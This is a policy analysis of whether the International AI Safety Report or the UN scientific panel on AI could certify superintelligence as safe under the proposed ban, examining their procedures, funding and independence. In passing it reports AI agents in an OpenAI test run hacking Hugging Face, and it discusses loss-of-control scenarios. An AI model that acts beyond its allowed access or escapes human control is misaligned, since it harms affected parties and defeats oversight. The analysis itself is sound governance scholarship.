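# The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI as possible certifiers of safe superintelligence

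## The proposed ban on superintelligence and the question of who would declare it safe

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies aim to, and a growing number of scientists and politicians want governments to forbid it, at least for now. The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, wrote and circulated it (Fortune, 2025).

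The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of a short preamble and a one-sentence demand. The preamble lists dangers from economic disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

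The signers are an unusual mix. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Bengio's signature is the most relevant here because he also chairs one of the two scientific bodies that might have to judge whether the ban should end.

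More than 1,000 people had signed at the launch. By 26 July 2026 the counter on the statement's site showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's separate list of open letters showed 134,015 in June 2026, which is inconsistent with the later, lower count. The lower figure is safer to cite because it comes with at least a partial breakdown.

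The statement would be hard to apply because it does not specify whose announcement would satisfy the consensus condition, what evidence the announcement would need, or how anyone would request one.

The institute's co-founder Max Tegmark has defended leaving this open. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the first round of argument, including Tegmark's point that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Another signer, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

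The comparison with child labour works for a campaign slogan but less well for the exit clause, because the campaigners against child labour never had to say when it would become safe. Ball told his critics that he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", and that the "until proven safe" part troubled him. Kokotajlo had assumed that the same clause was a concession to people like Ball. Whatever its purpose, a ban with a condition for ending it needs somebody to decide when the condition has been met.

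### Two scientific bodies that might judge

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a series of scientific reviews of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the available safeguards work. It began after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio has chaired it throughout. Independent experts write it, with advice from government nominees. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It summarises evidence and disagreement, and does not pass or fail particular AI systems.

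The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is newer than the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations dates it to 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. Its 40 members are instructed to inform policy without recommending any. They first met in March 2026, and in a preliminary report published on 1 July they warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, but they can respond to events sooner. In September, after AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the Panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement*.

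The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI are plausible candidates for judging whether a superintelligence is safe, since both bring together scientists from many countries and publish on AI risk with some official standing. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) treats expert consensus as a critical part of international cooperation on new technologies, and notes that people often compare the UN Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That comparison should make anyone drafting the ban cautious, because the climate panel reviews research on warming for governments and has never had to declare a particular power station or fuel safe.

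### Assessment, certification and authorisation

The approval of medicines shows the difference between reviewing evidence and giving a verdict. Suppose a company wants to sell its new blood pressure drug across the European Union.

Researchers with no part in approving the drug may review the published trials and report how far it lowers blood pressure, how often patients suffer side effects, and where the trials conflict. This is an *assessment*, a summary of what the evidence shows and where experts differ, without a yes-or-no verdict.

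The company meanwhile applies to the European Medicines Agency, where a committee of experts reviews the company's data and gives a formal opinion on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. That opinion serves as a *certification*, a formal finding that a named thing meets a stated safety standard.

The European Commission, not the committee, makes the legal decision that lets the company sell the drug. This decision is the *authorisation*. The Commission nearly always follows the committee, but it does not have to. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence and grants the approval, so people who ask for "an FDA for AI" are usually asking for both certification and authorisation.

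Reviewers can do their job well by reporting that experts disagree, but a certifier who does the same has left the applicant without an answer. Other researchers correct a review article that turns out wrong, but a certifier's mistake does more harm because people have already taken the drug.

The public buy-in condition is a matter of authorisation. Whether citizens want superintelligence is a question for voters and governments, and a panel of computer scientists has no special standing to answer it. The consensus condition is harder to classify because it can be read in two ways.

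The condition of scientific consensus can be read as a fact about opinion, which an assessment could establish by surveying scientists and finding that nearly all of them believe superintelligence can be built safely. The Report already describes where experts agree. But scientists might agree about a method in general while nobody has checked whether a given company is following it. The condition can also be read as requiring a finding about a specific project, which is certification. The wording slightly favors this second reading, because the consensus has to be that superintelligence "will be done" safely, and it is hard to see how scientists could know that without looking at who would be doing it.

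The ban is "not lifted before" the conditions hold. Read strictly, this wording makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could accept that the consensus existed and still keep the ban.

### The seven parts of a safety certificate

A certificate needs an object, the thing it covers, and a written standard for judging it. An applicant has to supply the evidence, and an examiner needs enough access to check it. The certificate also needs a decision rule that defines what counts as a yes, a legal effect that changes what somebody may do, and a way to be withdrawn when new facts come in. The table compares the European drug with the statement.

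| Part | A new medicine in the EU | The Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One named drug, at a stated dose, for a stated use | Partly blank: a kind of development, with no named system, project or company |
| Written standard | Legal requirements and published guidelines on quality, safety and efficacy | Blank: "safely and controllably", with no test for either word |
| Applicant | The manufacturer | Blank: nobody has a duty to bring evidence |
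| Examiner with access | An expert committee that sees the trial data and can demand more | Blank: "scientific", with no body and no right to inspect anything |
| Decision rule | The committee seeks consensus and otherwise votes by majority | Mostly blank: "broad" consensus, with no threshold and no list of who counts |
| Legal effect | The Commission may authorise sale; without that, sale is illegal | Partly blank: the ban may end, but under no particular law or treaty |
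| Withdrawal | The Commission can suspend or revoke the authorisation | Blank: there is no way to restore the ban |

A lawyer could fill some of these blanks quickly, but the written standard would take far longer because the signers do not agree on it. Bengio, in the comment that Hardin prints with the launch announcement, wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misaligned goals or malicious use. Russell, in the same announcement, describes the statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". Aircraft and medicines routinely meet Russell's test, but almost no technology would meet Bengio's.

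Accounts of the opinion poll that the institute released with the statement are just as loose. The poll found that 64% of US adults sided with the statement. Hardin describes them as wanting scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable. Fortune's wording is "provably safe and controllable", and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised an earlier open letter on extinction risk, also wrote of proof. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, does not think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. A certifier would have to know which of these standards the public supported.

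The scope of the proposed ban is also unsettled. The statement's preamble concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's announcement uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks", a lower bar. Ball's main objection concerns this definition. In Shapira's podcast debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball asked listeners to imagine a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and reasoned about law better than any person. He thought such a system would probably exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared, and that a legal definition of superintelligence would cover it, along with much else that people would want.

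Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could apply to any system that plausible experts think might cause harm, and list what the company must demonstrate, for instance that the system will not teach terrorists to make biological weapons or that its makers can keep it under control. This solves Ball's definitional problem, but it extends the law to every powerful AI system and replaces a one-time decision to lift a ban with a permanent licensing office. Ball remarked during the debate that Tegmark now seemed to want a licensing regime instead of a ban, and Tegmark did not object.

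They also disagreed over what a company could demonstrate. Ball pointed out that American aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write equivalent statements for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that a government can set an overall safety target, such as flight hours per failure, and leave the engineering to the company. He said that the law on nuclear power, for example, requires a builder to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before construction starts.

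Tegmark is right that a number is easier to police than a definition, but the figures for aircraft and reactors rest on long experience with similar machines and on components that engineers can test until they break. No superintelligence exists, so there are no failures to count. Part of the problem is timing. Drug companies may test a new medicine on volunteers, under separate permission, before anyone decides whether to approve it. The signers want a ban on development itself, so the examiner would have to reach a view before a superintelligence existed. Ball made this point in his opening remarks, saying that researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculation and must build at least large parts of it in a confined setting. He added that if only one approved group may do so, that group has a monopoly, which he also thinks is dangerous.

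Withdrawing approval may not work for superintelligence as it does for medicines. When a drug turns out to be harmful, regulators can revoke its authorisation, pharmacists withdraw it from sale and the harm mostly stops. A superintelligent system, however, might escape human control. AI researchers use *loss of control* for a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Tegmark's case for approval in advance depends on this possibility. He said society learned to live with cars by letting people crash and then adding seat belts, but some technologies are powerful enough that one mistake is too many. If he is right, a withdrawal clause would be useful only until a system escaped, so the examiner's initial decision would matter more than a drug regulator's does.

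### Who the organisers want to decide

The statement does not name a judge, but Tegmark, one of its organisers, described the kind he would like in his debate with Ball. He wanted independent scientists with no conflict of interest to make the decision, and he ruled out anyone who works for the companies. The company would have to persuade these scientists, who would weigh benefits against harms, as he says the FDA does with drugs.

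His example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, but he got the history wrong. He said that American women had taken it for morning sickness and that more than a hundred thousand American babies had been born without arms or legs. In fact, the FDA did not approve the drug at that time. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe, where doctors had been prescribing it. The real story supports his argument better than his version does, because the FDA required the manufacturer to show that the drug was safe and withheld approval when it had not.

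At the FDA, a small staff with full access to the data makes the decision without waiting for broad consensus in the profession, and outside scientists may disagree with it. Tegmark's regulator would therefore apply a different test from the statement's consensus condition, and a proposal could pass one and fail the other. His rule on conflicts of interest would also need care, because it would exclude many of the people who know the most advanced systems from the inside. Signing a petition brings no financial gain, but a company whose application failed would surely point out that the chair of the Report had publicly called for the ban.

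In a statement on 24 September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, called on every country to set up a licensing regime for AI. Companies would have to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, once before development and again before release. He noted the UN Panel's warning but did not propose the Panel or any other international body as the licensing authority.

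Legislators have also looked to national agencies. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a new cabinet-level agency would enforce the prohibition with advice from a board of experts, and advanced AI development would pause until a federal regulator had rules and model reviews in place. MeriTalk reports that the ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent, so no one would need to certify superintelligence as safe in order to lift it. The agency would still have to decide which systems fall under the ban, which is also a technical judgment that AI companies would have good reason to contest.

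One detailed plan for an international ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents the treaty as an example of how the statement's prohibition could work in practice. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would be in charge.

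Writers on the UN Panel have mostly discussed how it can produce good assessments. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) treats its design as a way to give countries a common understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, similarly hopes that the Panel will give governments shared evidence. He warns that such bodies lose authority when political legitimacy and scientific independence fall out of balance.

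The public debate over the statement does not seem to have included any plan to make the Report or the UN Panel the certifier of safe superintelligence. Anyone drafting such a plan would probably have no earlier proposal to build on, and would first have to find out what the chosen body's members are currently allowed to do and who could change that.

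## How the International AI Safety Report is made and who controls it

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, through an international and independent report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver the Report and gave him a secretariat inside its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is now called the AI Security Institute. No treaty obliges Britain or any other country to continue the Report.

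Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to it, and 96 contributed to the first full edition, which came out in January 2025 before a summit in Paris.

That edition was already out of date when it appeared. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a chair's note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the team wrote its risk assessments, and admitted that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of the results out of reach. OpenAI had not released o3, so he had little information beyond what the company had chosen to announce.

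The team then began issuing shorter updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition, which had over 100 contributors, followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi.

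Nobody appears to have announced a third edition. The obvious time for one would be June 2027, because every main edition so far has come out just before a summit, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets the next summit for 21 and 22 June. The public commitments to the Report date from early 2025, when the UK government undertook to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and named Bengio as chair for that year only. He went on to chair the 2026 edition, and the secretariat is still in London and Montreal. A law that relies on the Report to judge superintelligence should allow for the possibility that the Report will have ended before it is needed.

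### From first draft to final wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for making the Report in a short list of principles and procedures. The procedures apply only to the first report, in its interim and full versions, and the principles call for a review before any further one. No revised text seems to be public. Officials last updated the web notice that carries the rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), in July 2025, when the next edition was already under way, and changed only the list of panel members. The 2024 rules are therefore the best available guide to who decides, though perhaps not an exact one.

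The chair has the final decision on the Report's scope, its writers and its content, "including wording in the final version".

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), planning for the latest edition ran from February to July 2025, with two leaders of the first edition advising the chair. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria, headed a team of three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other contributors. The University of Cambridge (2026) announced that one of its PhD students, Tiancheng Hu, had co-written the section on current capabilities. That is normal for a literature review, and PhD students often know the newest results best, but a company applying for a safety certificate would surely ask about its examiners' qualifications.

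Specialists from outside the team read the early drafts. The consolidated draft then went to a much larger set of readers:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate;
- the Senior Advisers, two dozen prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu;
- 18 companies and 30 civil society groups.

The writers and the chair considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". None of these readers could require a change. The 2024 rules require the Expert Advisory Panel to meet at least twice for each report, but the chair also presides over those meetings, and in 2026 the panel gave "technical feedback only".

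Under the 2024 rules, if a country's nominee on the panel objects to a sentence, such as one about loss of control, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and the member may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, but the chair's wording stands. The interim report has a page near the end headed "Differing views". The rules give writers no equivalent right to record dissent, though they share credit for the whole text.

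When the UK government announced these rules in February 2024, it said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments must agree on the summary of each of that panel's reports line by line, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence, but no government can do that to the Report. This makes the Report quicker to produce and harder to water down, but it also means that no government has agreed to anything in it.

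It is unclear whether anyone has endorsed the report's contents. The 2025 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, the individual writers and advisers, or the governments that supported it. Under the softer 2026 disclaimer, the text does not "necessarily" represent their views. Both editions still give the chair "ultimate responsibility". This is reasonable for a review of other people's research, since its writers may summarise findings they doubt, but it would not work for a safety certificate, because someone has to believe the system is safe.

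Although the chair controls the wording, the public may hear a different message from readers of the full text. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report said in its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), that AI systems could complete some tasks that take "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, because the press release leaves out the word "reliably". But most people would learn about a safety certificate from its press release, and omitting a word like that could change the verdict they hear.

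### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio wrote that the team had narrowed the Report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered, and no longer has separate sections on market concentration or the gap in AI research between countries. It still covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

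Bengio said the Report's scope was narrowed because rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower Report complements the UN Panel, which has a broader remit.

The change brings the Report closer to the subject of the proposed ban, but it is still a review of general-purpose AI as a whole. It offers scenarios and forecasts of future progress, with help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. The writers consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Governments can plan around this range, but a certifier would need to know which kind of system it was dealing with.

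The episode also shows that the Report's scope is easy to change. Bengio refers to "extensive consultation" over the new scope, but if the 2024 rules still applied, he could have made the change without a vote. He or a successor could presumably shift the next edition towards superintelligence in the same way.

### Independence from governments and companies

Bengio (2024) wrote in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists, and he repeated this in 2025. Outsiders can comment on the report but cannot decide its content. The government goes further, claiming that "There was no industry or government influence over the content." This cannot be literally true, because the same page describes "valuable input" from industry leaders, which the writers included where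 they thought it necessary.

Britain's influence comes mainly through the secretariat. In 2026 nine of its 14 named staff worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat handles the recruitment of writers and advises the chair on whom to choose. It also sets up the Expert Advisory Panel, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Its officials could influence the text without writing any of it, for instance through how they summarise an objection for the chair. No evidence has emerged that they have done so. If the Report ever gave verdicts on whether AI systems were safe, the AI Security Institute's own tests would probably be part of the evidence, and its staff would also be running the secretariat of the body judging that evidence.

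The Crown owns the text, but this gives the government little control because the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy and adapt it. Funding probably matters more, but little has been published about it. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credits the UK's science and technology department with supporting the work. The front matter of the 2026 edition contains no budget, list of funders or information on whether the writers were paid. If Britain covers most of the cost, as seems likely, it could end the series by not renewing its support.

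Companies began reviewing the report after its first version. The interim report thanked five organisations, all based in the UK and none of them companies. By 2025 the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company is on the 2026 list.

Companies know things about their own systems that outsiders do not, so their comments probably make the text more accurate. But outsiders cannot see what those comments changed. The climate panel publishes reviewers' comments along with the writers' responses, while Bengio's team does not appear to.

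The two lists also don't separate industry from civil society cleanly. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, which represents India's technology companies. Several other groups on that list employ people who wrote the Report. SaferAI, for example, reviewed the Report, and one of its staff, Malcolm Murray, led a chapter.

The only line on conflicts of interest in the 2024 rules is that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The Report lists each contributor's employer, but the rules do not require anyone to declare shares, grants or consulting fees, and they have no procedure for standing aside. Some contributors have done more than the rules require. The 2025 edition notes that Pascale Fung served as a Senior Adviser before she took a job at Meta, which suggests that she stopped when she joined. Government nominees do not seem to be expected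 to do the same. The chief technology officer of Sony holds Japan's seat in the July 2025 list published as the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

### The chair's other roles

The UK government picked Bengio and does not appear to have published how it chose him or whom else it considered. He was clearly qualified, having won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The 2024 rules do not cover how to appoint a chair, how long a chair serves or how to remove one.

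Bengio is also a professor at the Université de Montréal, a scientific adviser to Mila and the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. He has since become co-chair of the UN Panel (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). He is also a campaigner, and told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies building the most powerful systems admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

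Bengio has signed a call for a ban and told the Security Council that the companies have no solution, so critics can fairly ask how he can oversee a neutral review of the same question. In its defence, the Report recommends no policy. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the February launch, quotes him in its headline as saying that "the ball is in policymakers' hands". The contributors also include people who disagree with him. Arvind Narayanan, a Senior Adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have argued at length that people should treat AI as a normal technology.

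This defence works for a review but much less well for a verdict, because Bengio would have to settle any disagreement himself, and his opinion on the question is already public. His role at LawZero creates a second problem. If a company asked for a certificate for a system built on LawZero's methods, Bengio would be judging his own organisation's work. A company that had taken a different approach could complain that a rival was judging it. A new chair would solve both problems, but somebody would first have to write rules for choosing one.

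### The United States leaves the Expert Advisory Panel

The 2026 edition lists panel members from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The 2025 edition listed the same countries and organizations, plus the United States. The American member in 2024 and 2025 was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's list from July 2025 names Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The panel lost its American member some time in the following seven months.

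Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had declined to back the Report, though he said the country had given feedback on earlier versions. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked why, and the American government does not seem to have given a reason since.

The decision fits a pattern. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts how Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A month later the government's standards agency told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, and in June the Department of Commerce removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The public record does not show whether the US objected to something in the text or simply lost interest in such projects.

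Losing the American government's support has had a modest effect on the Report as it stands. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write it, American companies still reviewed the draft, and the team published on time. The loss would matter far more to a certifier, because several of the companies that would need a certificate are American, and the American government would have to enforce any refusal. Because no country has a veto, the Report can continue when one leaves, but the same rule also leaves the American government free to ignore the result.

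### What the Report has of a certificate

Of the seven parts that a safety certificate needs, the Report has one in working order and pieces of two others.

| Part | What the Report has |
|---|---|
| Object | None. It covers general-purpose AI as a class and passes or fails no named system. |
| Written standard | None. It describes companies' safeguards but sets no level of safety that they must reach. |
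| Applicant | None. Companies may comment on a draft, and nobody has to submit evidence. |
| Examiner with access | Partial. It has more than 100 experts, but they cannot inspect a model or demand data. |
| Decision rule | Present, for wording. The chair decides when the panel cannot agree. |
| Legal effect | None. No law changes when an edition comes out. |
| Withdrawal | Partial. Updates and chair's notes can correct an edition, but there is no approval to revoke. |

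The decision rule is the most developed part of the report's process, and it should worry anyone drafting a law the most. If a law lifted the ban on superintelligence when "the International AI Safety Report finds" it safe, the only published rules would leave that finding to one person appointed by one government.

The rule against policy recommendations may be less of an obstacle to certification than it looks. A statement that a system meets a published standard is a technical finding, and governments could still decide what to do about it. The Report's purpose is a bigger obstacle, because it is meant to produce "up-to-date syntheses of scientific literature". Most of the evidence on whether a particular company could build a superintelligence safely would be in that company's own files, as most of the evidence about o3 was when Bengio wrote his note.

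## How the UN scientific panel is set up and who controls it

The UN Panel has a firmer legal footing than the Report because the UN General Assembly created the Panel and appointed its members. The Report depends on promises that governments made around a series of summits. World leaders agreed to set up such a panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted by consensus resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution also creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups at which the Panel presents its findings.

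### What resolution 79/325 lets the Panel do

The Panel's job is to write scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Depending on existing research would limit the Panel as a certifier for the same reason that relying on published literature limits the Report. The Panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives it no power to test models or demand documents.

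The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report of its assessments each year, plus thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. A finding that a system meets a written standard might be compatible with this instruction and with the International AI Safety Report's rule against recommendations. But the Panel seems to read its role more narrowly. According to its *FAQ*, the Panel does not regulate AI and will not make rules or "enforce standards".

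A verdict would most naturally come in a thematic brief, because an applicant would not want to wait up to a year for the annual report. But Tony Oweke points out in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

The resolution confines the Panel to the "non-military domain", so it could not assess a superintelligence that a defence ministry built or paid a company to build. A ban that relied on the Panel would have to name another judge for military projects or keep them illegal. Even then, it might be unclear whether the Panel could assess civilian projects, because a system that outperforms people at nearly everything would have military uses whoever built it.

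The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They have the UN legal status of experts on mission and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Their three-year terms end on 11 February 2029, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. In his debate with Max Tegmark, Dean Ball expected a system to meet a legal definition of superintelligence by about 2030. If he is right, that system would have to be judged by a later panel whose members have not been appointed yet.

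No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, and 34 other countries have one each. These limits stop any one country from dominating the Panel but do much less to curb an industry's influence. By Oweke's count, four members work mainly for big American technology companies, twice the number of American members.

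The resolution's largest gap is that it does not set out how the Panel makes decisions. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of all member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on similar rules for the AI Panel and settled for a vague text. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a light role in guiding its administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules, and they do not appear to have published any.

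### How the UN chose the members

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. Particle.news reports that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, to the General Assembly. Under the resolution, he had to look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders, and to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments.

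The Assembly normally approves such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote, held on 12 February 2026. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the result as 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. European countries voted in favour alongside Russia and China. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

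Before the Panel had published anything, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going far beyond its mandate and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". However, the American government had let the resolution creating the Panel pass by consensus six months earlier. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that other countries disputed the American view, including Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries.

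Ukraine abstained because it was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a country that distrusted one candidate could not reject only that person. A company facing an unfavourable verdict could raise the same kind of doubt about any member from a country where the state has close links with universities.

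In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by a much closer vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The European Union objected as well as the United States, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft appears to be the Russian one that РАПСИ, a Russian legal news agency, describes in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). That Russian draft supports the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Many of the 57 may have objected to the draft's wording or to its sponsor rather than to the Panel. Even so, a proposal to give the Panel new powers may not pass the Assembly by as wide a margin as the earlier 117 to 2.

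### How the Panel wrote its preliminary report

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members then had about three months to write a report in time for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, according to the report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

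The hurry led to errors. At least seven works appear twice in the 386-entry reference list. In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous". These errors do little harm in a preliminary review, but a company's lawyers would look for such errors in a certificate.

The Panel describes its report as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that few outsiders reviewed it before publication. By contrast, drafts of the International AI Safety Report went to government nominees, companies and civil society groups. The Panel's process gave companies fewer chances to influence the text and outsiders fewer chances to catch mistakes.

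The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, headed by the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Oweke says that governments had been unwilling to give the office this job, and the resolution instead asks for support from across the UN system. The preliminary report lists nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies, and three people from the United Nations University who helped edit and draft it. These three answered to the Panel on content and to their university on administrative matters, an arrangement meant to keep UN officials from steering the text.

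The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stated in its September press release that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments hear the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but delegations cannot block a sentence as they can at the climate panel. As a result, no government has accepted the findings, which is also true of the International AI Safety Report.

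Governments have more influence over the money. The resolution tells the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat says the Panel could not have done its work without their help. If that is true, a few donors could cripple the Panel by withdrawing, without a General Assembly vote.

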